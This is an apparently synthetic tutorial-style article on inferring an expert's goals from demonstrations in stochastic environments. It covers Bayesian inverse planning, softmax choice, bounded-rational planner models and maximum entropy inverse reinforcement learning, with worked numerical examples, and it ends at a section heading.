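# Inferring an expert's goals from demonstrations when the environment is stochastic

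## Telling what an expert intended from what happened

Inverse reinforcement learning and goal recognition are two families of methods for inferring someone's goals from a record of what they did. Roboticists use them to teach machines by example, and cognitive scientists use them to model how people interpret one another's actions. The learner is the person or program making the inference, and the expert is the person or system being observed. An expert need only be pursuing some goal, and may pursue it badly. The inference is fairly easy when each action has one certain result. In a stochastic environment, the same action can lead to different results, so an expert can choose well and still end up somewhere they never wanted to go. A learner who looks only at where the expert ended up will then infer the wrong goal.

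Children face a version of this problem before they can talk about it. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds on five objects built in his laboratory so that no child could have seen them before. He divided the children into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete a target act with each object: pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, press a recessed button with a stick, drape a nylon loop over a prong, lower a string of beads into a cylinder, or fit a plastic square over a peg. A second group watched the adult try and fail. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, the loop fell to the table, and the stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He failed three times with each object, in about twenty seconds, without showing disappointment in his words or face. The other two groups were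 controls. One saw no demonstration, and the other saw the adult handle the objects for just as long without performing or attempting the act. Every child then had twenty seconds with each object.

Children who saw only failed attempts produced the target act in 40 of 50 trials (80%). Those who saw it done successfully produced it in 38 of 50 (76%), which was not a statistically significant difference, while the control groups produced it in 24% and 20% of trials. The children were also able to copy movements they saw, since nine in ten of those who watched the adult only handle the objects reproduced at least one of his arbitrary movements. If the children who saw failures had taken the outcome for the goal, they would have dropped the loop on the table, as the adult had.

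In a further experiment with sixty children, Meltzoff compared a person with a machine whose pincers pulled at the dumbbell and slid off its ends much as fingers would. Sixty percent of the children who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. The children evidently did not infer the goal from the pattern of movement alone.

How much the children inferred about the adult is less certain. Meltzoff did not claim that they attributed a mental state to the adult, since they may only have seen a goal in the action. In later experiments, infants produced comparable numbers of target acts over the full twenty seconds after experimenters drew their attention to what the objects could do or to how close together the parts lay. Some of the children's success may therefore have come from knowing which goals were plausible for such objects, and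 less of it from watching the adult's hands. A footnote also explains that the adult's real aim was to look as if he were trying, so strictly speaking the children inferred a goal he did not have.

### States, actions and goals

A learner needs a mathematical description of the world in which the expert acts, usually a Markov decision process. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a drone that has to cross a grid of squares through a storm. A state describes the situation at one moment, which for the drone is the square it occupies. An action is something the decision-maker can do, here a command to go up, down, left or right, or to land. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for a given current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state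 and action, not on how the drone got to its square.

In the textbook's storm, the wind overrides a command to move with probability $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the eye of the storm, and then pushes the drone in a random direction. With the exercise's settings ($\sigma = 10$, the eye at square (15, 15), the destination at (19, 9)), the wind takes over about 30% of the time at the drone's starting square in the top left corner and about 80% of the time one square to the left of the destination. There, a drone commanded to go right does so only about 40% of the time, and in half of those cases the wind happened to push it right. An onlooker who read each movement from that square as the pilot's command would therefore be wrong about 60% of the time.

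A reward function assigns a numerical score to states or actions. The drone, for example, loses a point for every step away from its destination, and 100 points if it has not arrived when its fuel runs out. The learner assumes that the expert seeks a high expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions taken between them.

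These pieces fit together in one formula. If $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $\pi$ the policy, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps is

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\,\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\,\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Each step of a demonstration contributes two factors to its probability, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the expert's choice of action and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for the random outcome of that action. The expert's goal affects the first factor but not the second. For example, a drone's destination doesn't change how the wind blows. Whether a method can distinguish luck from intention depends largely on whether it keeps these factors separate.

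A goal is a state or condition that the expert is trying to bring about. It amounts to a simple reward function, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. Reward functions can express more than goals, such as a driver's willingness to take a longer road if it has fewer stop signs. A subgoal is an intermediate goal that the expert pursues during one part of a trajectory. For example, a drone that visits a charging station on the way to its destination may spend half the flight appearing to head the wrong way, and a learner that considers only final destinations will misread that half.

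### What the methods take in and return

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from an expert's trajectories and infers a reward function that would explain them. Most IRL methods also need the transition probabilities, or at least a way to try out policies. Gammelli and colleagues describe the common procedure as a loop in which the learner adjusts the reward function, finds the best policy under it, and repeats until the result stops changing.

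Inferring a reward function is useful because the function can still apply in places where the expert never went. For example, a robot that only copies a driver's turns has no turn to copy at an unfamiliar intersection, whereas one that has learned the driver's preference for fast roads can plan a new route. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy then does equally well.

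Goal recognition is a narrower task. It takes observations of an agent, often incomplete, and a set of candidate goals, and returns a probability for each goal or a ranking of them. People seem to do something similar routinely. The review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* cites several studies in which people attributed plans and goals to agents they watched, and could predict what the agents would do next.

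Verma and Rao, in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, built a goal recogniser with Meltzoff's infants in mind. Their learner moves through a seven-by-seven maze where each move usually takes it to the intended square but sometimes takes it to a neighbouring one or leaves it where it was. It first explores the maze to estimate the transition probabilities and learns a separate policy for each goal. Then it watches a teacher, using its own policies as a stand-in for the teacher's, and after every observation updates the probability that the teacher is heading for each of three squares. In one demonstration the teacher took a detour and stopped short of the goal. The learner still identified the correct square and walked there without the detour, much as the infants had completed actions that the adult left unfinished. The result is modest because there were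 only three candidates and the true goal was among them, and Verma and Rao say that scaling the approach up to something like a humanoid robot remains an open problem.

A learner can reason forward through a trajectory, asking at each step which actions a given goal would make likely. Backward inference starts from later states, or from the final outcome, and works back to the goal or to earlier actions. This is often sound. For example, if the record omits an action, the state that followed is good evidence of what the action was. In a cruder version, the learner assumes that the expert meant to end up wherever the trajectory ended. That learner would wrongly conclude that the adult in Meltzoff's experiment, who dropped a loop while trying to hang it on a prong, wanted the loop on the table.

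Some robotics methods deliberately use outcomes this way. Gammelli and colleagues describe training a policy on trajectories, each labelled with an outcome it actually reached, so that an operator can later ask the robot for any such outcome. Hindsight relabelling produces labels of this kind. The training teaches a robot how to get to places without assuming anything about what the demonstrator wanted, but reading the label as the demonstrator's goal can lead to errors.

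Success can also make a lucky action look like a good one. Verma and Rao's learner updated its policies only from runs that reached the goal, so a lucky move got as much credit as a well-chosen one. Over many runs the luck averaged out, and the learner's most probable action in each square came to match the optimal one, but this averaging isn't possible when a learner has seen only one trajectory.

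### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose a drone moves left although every plausible destination lies to its right. The pilot may have commanded "right", but a storm blew the drone left. This is transition noise, which is randomness in what happens after the pilot has chosen an action.

The pilot may also have commanded "left" by mistake, out of haste or bad planning. This is choice noise, the expert's own departures from the best action. Learners usually assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. In softmax choice, the standard model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected value.

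The drone may also have gone right while the camera recorded the wrong square or lost sight of the drone. Verma and Rao simulate both faults. In their maze, each square produces a given observation only with some probability, and when something blocks the view, the learner receives a symbol that carries no information about the teacher's location.

The last possibility is that the move was sensible and the learner does not know enough to see why. Perhaps a strong wind on the direct route makes a detour the better bet. Here the learner is ignorant of the transition probabilities, and more experience of the wind would cure that, whereas no amount of experience makes the wind itself less random. The ignorance can be expensive in the meantime. Verma and Rao found that their learner's policies improved only once its estimates of the transition probabilities had become fairly accurate, because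 plans based on poor estimates rarely reached the goal. (The pilot may be wrong about the wind too, which is a separate difficulty.)

A single movement seldom shows which of these explanations is right, and choosing the wrong one can seriously mislead the learner about the pilot's goal. If the learner attributes the storm's effects to the pilot, it will infer that he wanted whatever happened. A learner that assumes the pilot never makes mistakes can permanently rule out his true goal after seeing a single error.

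Whether an error is transition noise or choice noise also depends on what counts as an action. When the adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell, the slip was an unlucky result if the action was "pull the ends apart", but a poor choice if the action was the exact movement of the fingers. Either description is valid, but a learner has to choose one before assigning probabilities, or it may count the slip twice.

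### The two-door example

The difficulty remains even in a problem with only one decision. An expert stands in front of two doors, A and B, and can go left or right. Neither direction is certain to lead to either door.

| Action | Chance of reaching door A | Chance of reaching door B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The expert's goal is one of the two doors. Reaching that door is worth 1, and reaching the other is worth 0. The learner initially gives each door a probability of 0.5 of being the goal. The expert and the learner both know the numbers in the table. The expert acts once, and the learner sees, without error, which way the expert went and which door the expert reached.

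The table specifies the transition noise, so the learner knows the transition probabilities, and its observations are accurate. The choice noise, meaning how reliably the expert picks the direction that better suits the goal, is still unknown. The learner also sees only one attempt. Meltzoff's children saw the stick miss to the left, to the right and too high, and three misses around the button are stronger evidence that it was the target than one miss would be.

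Suppose the expert goes left and ends at door B, although left is the better choice for someone who wants door A. A learner who judges by the action will infer that the expert wanted A, and one who judges by the outcome will infer B. A learner who lets the two observations offset each other will put the odds near even. Which door did the expert intend, and how confident can the learner be?

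## Inferring a goal from the actions chosen

The expert who went left and ended at door B probably wanted door A. If the expert chooses fairly reliably, the probability is about 0.88, whichever door the expert reached. This answer comes from Bayesian inverse planning, which infers the goal that would have made someone's actions sensible.

### From action values to choice probabilities

The learner takes each candidate goal in turn and solves the planning problem as if that goal were its own. The result is a value for every action in every state. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, define the value of action $a$ in state $s$, for someone with goal $g$, as

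$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_g(s') - C(a).$$

Here $V_g(s')$ is how good the next state is for someone with that goal, and $C(a)$ is the cost of the action. The sum averages over every state the action might lead to, so the action's score doesn't depend on which one actually occurred. In a maze, the value of each square depends on the values of its neighbours, so the learner starts with rough guesses and repeatedly updates each square from the squares around it until the values stop changing. This procedure is called value iteration.

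The two-door example needs no iteration. Actions carry no penalty and reaching the door the expert wants is worth 1, so for an expert who wants A, going left is worth 0.7 and going right is worth 0.3. For an expert who wants B, the values are reversed.

Next, the learner turns values into probabilities of choice. Under softmax choice, an expert with goal $g$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

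The number $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, sets how reliable the expert is. When $\beta$ is zero, the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action. The probability of each choice depends on the action values only through their differences.

With an inverse temperature of 5, an expert who wants A goes left with probability

$$\frac{e^{5 \times 0.7}}{e^{5 \times 0.7} + e^{5 \times 0.3}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88,$$

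and an expert who wants B goes left with probability 0.12. The 5 is an assumption about the expert, and nothing in a single observation can check it. At an inverse temperature of 1 the first figure would be 0.60, and at 10 it would be 0.98.

Softmax choice is partly a convenience, but it also has a theoretical justification. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites earlier work that derives it as the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between the actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are better. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from situations described in words, uses softmax choice because it can account for random departures from the best action. This reason does not extend to systematic departures.

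### Why the transition probabilities cancel

Suppose the learner has a complete trajectory, with states and actions, and a prior probability $P(g)$ for each goal. Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a goal, meaning its probability given the evidence, proportional to the prior times the probability of the trajectory under that goal. Writing out each step's two factors, for choice and for chance, gives

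$$P(g \mid \tau) = \frac{P(g)\, p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\, p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_{g'}(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)} = \frac{P(g) \prod_t \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{g'} P(g') \prod_t \pi_{g'}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities do not depend on the expert's goal, so they multiply the numerator and every term of the denominator in Bayes' rule by the same amount and cancel. The learner can therefore compute each goal's posterior by multiplying its prior by the likelihoods of the expert's actions under that goal, then dividing by the sum of these products over all goals.

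For the expert who went left and reached B, the term for goal A is 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.132, and the term for goal B is 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.018. The posterior for A is 0.132 / 0.150, or 0.88. If the expert had reached A, both terms would contain 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the posterior would be the same.

The expert made only one decision, and the learner has already counted it, so counting the door as a second clue would be a mistake. A learner who did so, reasoning that people who want A usually get to A, would multiply the odds on A by a further 3/7 and arrive at 0.76.

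The transition probabilities still matter, because they sit inside the action values. If going left had led to A only 30% of the time, the same step to the left would have pointed to B with probability 0.88. Someone watching a golfer aim well to the left of the flag needs to know about the wind before the aim means anything, but once they know about the wind, where the ball lands tells them nothing more about the target. (A golfer who is wrong about the wind raises a separate problem.)

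The transition probabilities also cancel only if the learner observes both the states and the actions in full. If it sees states but not actions, it must sum over the actions that could have produced each change of state, and the transition probabilities in that sum do not cancel. Missing states have a similar effect. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goal and beliefs from its actions alone, so the posterior sums over the possible states and keeps the transition term.

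### How noise weakens evidence

A noisier environment still makes each action less informative, even though the outcome drops out of the calculation. Let $e$ be the slip probability, the chance that going left leads to B or going right leads to A. In the original example, $e$ is 0.3. For an expert who wants A, going left is worth $1-e$ and going right is worth $e$, a difference of $1-2e$. With an inverse temperature of 5, going left adds $5(1-2e)$ to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) on A.

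An expert who wants A sometimes goes right by mistake, however, and that action reduces the evidence for A by as much as a correct action increases it. Let $x = 5(1-2e)$ be this amount. The average evidence an action gives for the true goal is $x$ times the difference between the chance of a correct choice and the chance of a mistake, which equals $x \tanh(x/2)$.

| Slip probability | Log-odds from one action | Posterior for A after "left" | Average evidence per action |
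|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 4.93 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 3.86 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Raising the slip probability from 0.3 to 0.45 cuts the log-odds from one action by a factor of four, but it cuts the average evidence by a factor of about twelve because the expert now goes the wrong way 38% of the time instead of 12%, so more actions cancel out. For the expected log-odds to reach the equivalent of 99-to-1 odds, a learner would need about three independent attempts at the lower slip probability and about 38 at the higher one.

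The effect comes entirely from the expert's choices. An expert who never made mistakes would go left every time, even at a slip probability of 0.45, and observing one choice would be enough to infer the goal. Under softmax choice, people make more mistakes when the better action is only slightly better. This is a plausible assumption about people, but the factor of twelve depends on it.

### What a slip can reveal

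Noise can also create evidence about the expert's goal. Suppose the expert has gone left, ended at door B, and then unexpectedly learns that they can either stay there or go back for one last attempt without penalty. For someone who wants A, staying is worth 0 and a second attempt is worth 0.7. For someone who wants B, staying is worth 1 and going back is worth at most 0.7. Under softmax choice, an expert who wants A has a 97% chance of going back, compared with 18% for one who wants B.

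If the expert goes back, the posterior for A rises from 0.88 to about 0.98, and a second step to the left takes it above 0.99. If the expert stays, the posterior for A falls to 0.21. So the door reached on the first attempt is not itself evidence about the goal, but reaching it makes the expert's next choice informative.

These numbers hold only if the expert doesn't expect the option. An expert who knew about the second attempt from the start would lose less by going the wrong way first. Left would then be worth 0.91 and right 0.79 to someone who wants A, and the first step would add only 0.6 to the log-odds instead of 2. When mistakes are easy to undo, a learner can infer less from them, at least until the expert undoes them.

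Slips help most when the routes to different goals overlap. For example, a drone may have two possible destinations whose shortest routes share their first ten squares. In calm air, the pilot's commands over those squares fit both destinations equally well, so the learner gains no information about the goal. If a gust blows the drone north, a pilot bound for the southern destination has a reason to steer back, while a pilot bound for the northern one may not.

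### Do people infer goals this way?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared this calculation with human judgement. Their participants watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high, with three goals marked A, B and C and a wall in the way. In some mazes the wall had a gap. The cover story was that scientists had filmed intelligent aliens.

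The researchers compared four models, all using softmax choice. In the simplest, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, the agent can switch goals after any step, with a fixed probability. In the third, the agent can have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. The last is a rule of thumb, based only on the most recent move, that the agent wants whatever it just moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 clips, each of which stopped before the agent reached its goal, and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same agent and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgement, with cross-validation to guard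 against overfitting.

| Model | Goal so far | Goal in retrospect | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Baker and colleagues point out that all the models made similar predictions on most clips in the first experiment, since any method can easily infer the goal of an agent walking straight towards it. This helps explain why the rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model, and it makes that result weak evidence against the idea that people do something as elaborate as inverse planning. The models' predictions differ on the clips with a gap in the wall.

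An agent heading for B could take a short cut through the gap. When the agent went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the last few steps suited both goals equally. The rule of thumb gave the two goals almost equal odds there. People evidently considered the route the agent had not taken, as inverse planning does when it compares the value of the chosen action with that of the alternatives. If the agent then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, whereas the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

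The second experiment is a weaker test of the models than it appears from its numbers. The fixed-goal and subgoal models must give the same answer at every point on a path, so they could not match judgements that varied along it. The instructions also told participants that the scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have encouraged participants to see changes of mind.

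No single model matched people's judgements best in every experiment. The researchers also measured how well each model explained the agents' paths, without using the human ratings. In each experiment, the model that best explained the paths was also the one that best matched the ratings. This partly answers the objection that the researchers had enough models for one of them to fit any result. Participants may therefore have chosen the kind of goal to attribute from the evidence, much as they chose the goal itself.

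The fitted inverse temperatures also show that softmax choice can hide a model's failure to consider enough kinds of goal. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model did best at 0.5 and the changing-goal model at 2, where a lower value means that the agent chooses more randomly. A learner that considers too few kinds of goal can still explain a detour, or any other behaviour those goals don't account for, but only by treating the agent as erratic.

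The agents' moves in these mazes always succeeded. The experiments therefore show that people weigh choices roughly as inverse planning does when there is no transition noise, but they do not test whether people correctly allow for bad luck when moves can fail. The researchers also did not tell participants the penalty for each move or how the agents chose. They assumed that participants already had suitable beliefs about both, and said that future work should test this.

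### Experts who plan only a few steps ahead

The calculation so far assumes that the expert knows the value of every action and errs only in choosing between them. But people also fail to think ahead. For example, someone might leave the house without their keys and let the door lock behind them, even though they want to get back in that evening. A softmax learner computes that letting the door lock has a very low value for anyone who wants to get back in, so it wrongly treats the action as strong evidence that the person doesn't want to.

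In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model the expert's mistakes as errors in planning rather than in choosing actions. The expert searches ahead from the current state but considers only a limited number of states before stopping. This limit varies at random, with middling values more common than very small or very large ones. The search is also noisy, and is guided by a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. The expert then carries out the partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

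Such an expert might have had too many possible plans for the learner to add them all up. The researchers' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, instead uses a sample of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every new observation, the algorithm extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that made the observation more likely. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the rest. It can also bring back a dropped goal or revise a plan from the point where the plan went wrong. Each goal's share of the weight approximates its posterior probability.

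This saves a great deal of computing, since the learner plans only as far ahead as it estimates the expert did. It also lets the learner infer the goal behind a failed attempt. In one of the test puzzles, an agent wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one clip, the agent uses its first key on a door that leads towards the blue gem when it should have collected two more keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. When the agent unlocks the door, the algorithm still infers that it wants the blue gem, because unlocking the door looks like progress to someone planning only a few steps ahead.

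In another clip, the agent picks up a key, sets off, and has to turn back for a second one. The algorithm's probabilities over time correlated at 0.99 with those of human observers. A softmax learner's correlated at 0.80, and it kept favouring the yellow gem after the agent had turned back. Under softmax choice, undoing a step is a fairly ordinary mistake, so the learner gave too little weight to the agent turning back. Across ten clips, the correlations were 0.89 for the new algorithm and 0.51 for the softmax learner.

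That comparison had only eight participants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a pilot. They generally left the softmax learner's inverse temperature at 1, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

How well the new algorithm identifies the true goal, compared with softmax learners, depends on the size of the problem. By three-quarters of the way through a trajectory, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of the gem puzzles. A softmax learner that planned by sampling states at random did so in 33%, no better than guessing among three gems, because its planning never converged. It also took an average of 154 seconds per step, while the new algorithm took less than one. But in a small taxi puzzle with 125 states, where full planning is easy, the softmax learner scored 92% and the new algorithm 67%. Another softmax learner, which received the trajectories in advance so that it could focus on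 the relevant states, beat the new algorithm at the three-quarter mark in all four domains. Much of the new algorithm's advantage therefore comes from making the computation feasible.

Most of these tests used trajectories generated by the researchers' own planners. On trajectories from five real people, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in one domain and 73% in the other. Actions always worked as intended in both sets of tests, and the researchers leave stochastic environments to future work. The model expert replans after an unexpected outcome, so the design could accommodate actions that fail, but the experiments didn't test whether the algorithm can distinguish a failed action from a bad plan.

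### How far to trust softmax choice

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), including three of the algorithm's creators, ran a larger comparison in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. They added two kinds of mistake to the limited planner, so the expert can now carry out the wrong action by accident or briefly confuse the goal with a similar one. This time they also fitted the softmax model's inverse temperature to the human data.

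The full model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people on gem puzzles. It differed most clearly from the softmax model on irreversible failures. When an agent wasted a key on the first of two doors to the red gem, people became confident that it wanted the red gem, and the full model also gave that goal a high probability. The softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. This is the same kind of error as inferring the goal from the outcome, except that here the agent failed because of its own shortsightedness rather than the wind.

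Twenty-seven people judged the goals of agents that stacked lettered blocks into words, and the full model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.86. One agent spelled "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People recognized the misspelling, but the softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

In other cases, softmax choice slightly outperformed the full model on accidental actions in the gem puzzles, and its inferences correlated highly with people's on planning mistakes that took only a move or two to correct. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that a learner can treat such brief lapses as noise without much harm. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a later version of the same approach, combines the two ideas by having agents plan with limited effort and then make a softmax choice based on their estimated costs.

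Softmax choice also treats each decision as independent, but *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that people tend to do the same thing each time they meet the same state, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited thought. A learner that assumes independence can therefore overcount the evidence. In the two-door example, one step to the left gives odds of about 7 to 1 on A, and five independent steps would give about 22,000 to 1. If the expert made one decision and then repeated it from habit, the odds after five steps are still only about 7 to 1.

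A single inverse temperature also implies that the expert is equally reliable everywhere. A driver may choose well at a familiar junction but badly at a roundabout. If the expert is unreliable at choosing between the two doors, with an inverse temperature of 0.5 instead of 5, the step to the left gives A a probability of only 0.55, whereas a learner that assumed 5 would report 0.88.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how much such errors matter. They call a model of behaviour robust to an error if a learner with unlimited data still infers a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter test requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the softmax model passes the stricter test when the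 learner assumes the wrong inverse temperature. A model that assumes experts act perfectly is robust to essentially no errors.

That result applies when the assumed inverse temperature is wrong by the same factor in every state. If the expert's reliability varies between states, the best action in each state is still the most common one, so the learner can identify it with unlimited data. But the learner will misjudge how much the choice matters to the expert. For example, if a driver chooses almost at random at a roundabout, the learner will infer that the driver has little preference among the exits. A driver who regularly takes the wrong exit because they plan only one turn ahead will also mislead the learner about the best action.

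Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant with a function $\beta(s)$ that the learner estimates along with the reward. One person's behaviour isn't enough to separate the two, because indifference and incompetence produce the same scattered choices. Lerner therefore proposes watching several people who want the same thing but have different strengths, and attributing what they share to the reward and what differs to skill. He recovered the right parameters in a small grid world, using simulated agents that followed his own model. He also designed tests on human players of the cooking game Overcooked, but did not run them.

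## Maximum entropy methods and the treatment of chance

A list of candidate goals leaves out preferences such as a taxi driver's dislike of left turns, so capturing them requires inferring a whole reward function. Maximum entropy IRL is an influential way to do this, but in stochastic environments its original version attributes chance outcomes to the expert's intentions.

### Matching the expert's features

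The learner first chooses some features, which are measurable properties of states, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights it doesn't know. For a driver, the features might be miles of interstate, miles of local road and the number of left turns. If $f(\tau)$ lists the totals along a trajectory and $\theta$ lists the weights, the trajectory's reward is $R(\tau) = \theta^\top f(\tau)$.

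*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) builds on an earlier result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, any policy with the same average feature totals as the expert earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore do as well as the expert without knowing exactly what the expert wanted.

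However, many policies match the same averages. If a driver's trips contain two left turns on average, the learner could match this by always making two, or by making none on half its trips and four on the rest. The second option implies a preference for extremes that the data don't support. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, among all those that match the expert's averages. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the learner assumes as little as possible beyond what it observed.

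When every action has one certain result, the solution is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and those with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. The weights enter the mathematics as Lagrange multipliers, one for each average that the distribution has to match. To find them, the learner compares the expert's averages with the model's and adjusts. If the expert drives more interstate miles than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up.

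The maximum entropy model differs from applying softmax choice to ordinary action values. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. Softmax choice splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider this an advantage, since routes with the same reward should have the same probability. One could also object that a trivial variation on a route counts as another route and draws probability away from the rest.

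They tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model predicted the most likely route between the start and end of each of 7,403 trips it had not trained on, and these routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes. The figure was 77.3% for the softmax model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The differences are modest but statistically significant. The researchers treated the road network as deterministic, meaning that a driver who turned into a street always ended up in it, so the results don't show how the model handles chance.

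### How the 2008 model handles chance

To extend the model to stochastic environments, Ziebart and colleagues imagine that chance has already settled what every action would lead to. Once those outcomes are fixed, the world is deterministic and the formula above applies. The learner then averages over all the ways chance might have settled things. This average is usually too hard to compute, so they assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising number is the same for every set of outcomes. The result is a much simpler distribution:

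$$P(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\; e^{R(\tau)} \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Each trajectory's weight is the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its reward. This formula gives the wrong answer in the two-door example.

Let the expert's goal door be worth 5 and the other door 0. (The model has no separate inverse temperature, so a reward of 5 plays the part that a reward of 1 and an inverse temperature of 5 played before.) For an expert who wants A, the four possible trajectories have these weights:

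| Trajectory | Weight if the goal is A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left, reaches A | $0.7\,e^5 = 103.9$ | 0.695 |
| Left, reaches B | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Right, reaches A | $0.3\,e^5 = 44.5$ | 0.298 |
| Right, reaches B | 0.7 | 0.005 |

The first and third rows add up to 0.993, so the model predicts that an expert who wants A will almost always reach it. But no policy can reach A more than 70% of the time. The model exceeds that limit because it changes the environment's odds. In the model, 99.7% of trajectories that begin with a step to the left end at A, compared with 70% in the actual environment. For trajectories that begin with a step to the right, the figures are 98.5% and 30%.

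Suppose the learner sees the expert go left and reach B. The trajectory's weight is 0.3 if the goal is A and $0.3\,e^5$ if the goal is B, and the normalising number is the same for both goals. The factor of 0.3 cancels, leaving odds of $e^5$ to 1, or a probability of 0.993, that the expert wanted B. The action likelihood instead gave A a probability of 0.88. The transition probability cancels in both calculations, but this one then depends on the reward of the door the expert reached, while the earlier one depends on the probability of the expert's choice. The direction the expert went therefore doesn't affect the answer here, and the model would have given B the same 0.993 if the expert had gone right and reached B.

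The simplifying assumptions make this error worse, but it remains without them. If the outcomes of going left and going right are independent, the full average for two doors predicts that an expert who wants A will reach it 79% of the time, which is still too high. After "left" and door B, it gives B a probability of 0.65. The error comes from fixing the outcomes in advance, because the formula for a deterministic world then describes an expert who can see them before choosing.

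A learner that ignores the door and uses only the model's action probabilities does better, but not well. Under the 2008 model, an expert who wants A goes left with probability 0.70, so a step to the left gives A a posterior of 0.70. Raising the reward hardly helps, because however much the expert wants A, the model predicts that they would reach it even after going right, and so they would still go right 30% of the time.

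More demonstrations do not always correct the error. Suppose going left leads to A 40% of the time, going right leads to A 20% of the time, and both otherwise lead to B. An expert who wants A and always goes left will reach B in about 60 of 100 attempts. With the reward fixed at 5, the 2008 model gives odds of more than ten million to one that the expert wants B, although every choice was the better one for reaching A. The same error could occur with anyone who repeatedly attempts something difficult and usually fails.

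In this case the learner can avoid the wrong conclusion by estimating the size of the reward from the data instead of fixing it, but it will then underestimate how much the expert cares. In the original example, an expert who wants A and chooses with an inverse temperature of 5 reaches A about 65% of the time. The 2008 model matches that frequency with a reward of only 0.63. This low estimate implies that the expert failed because its desire for A was weak, when the main cause was the doors.

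### Maximum causal entropy

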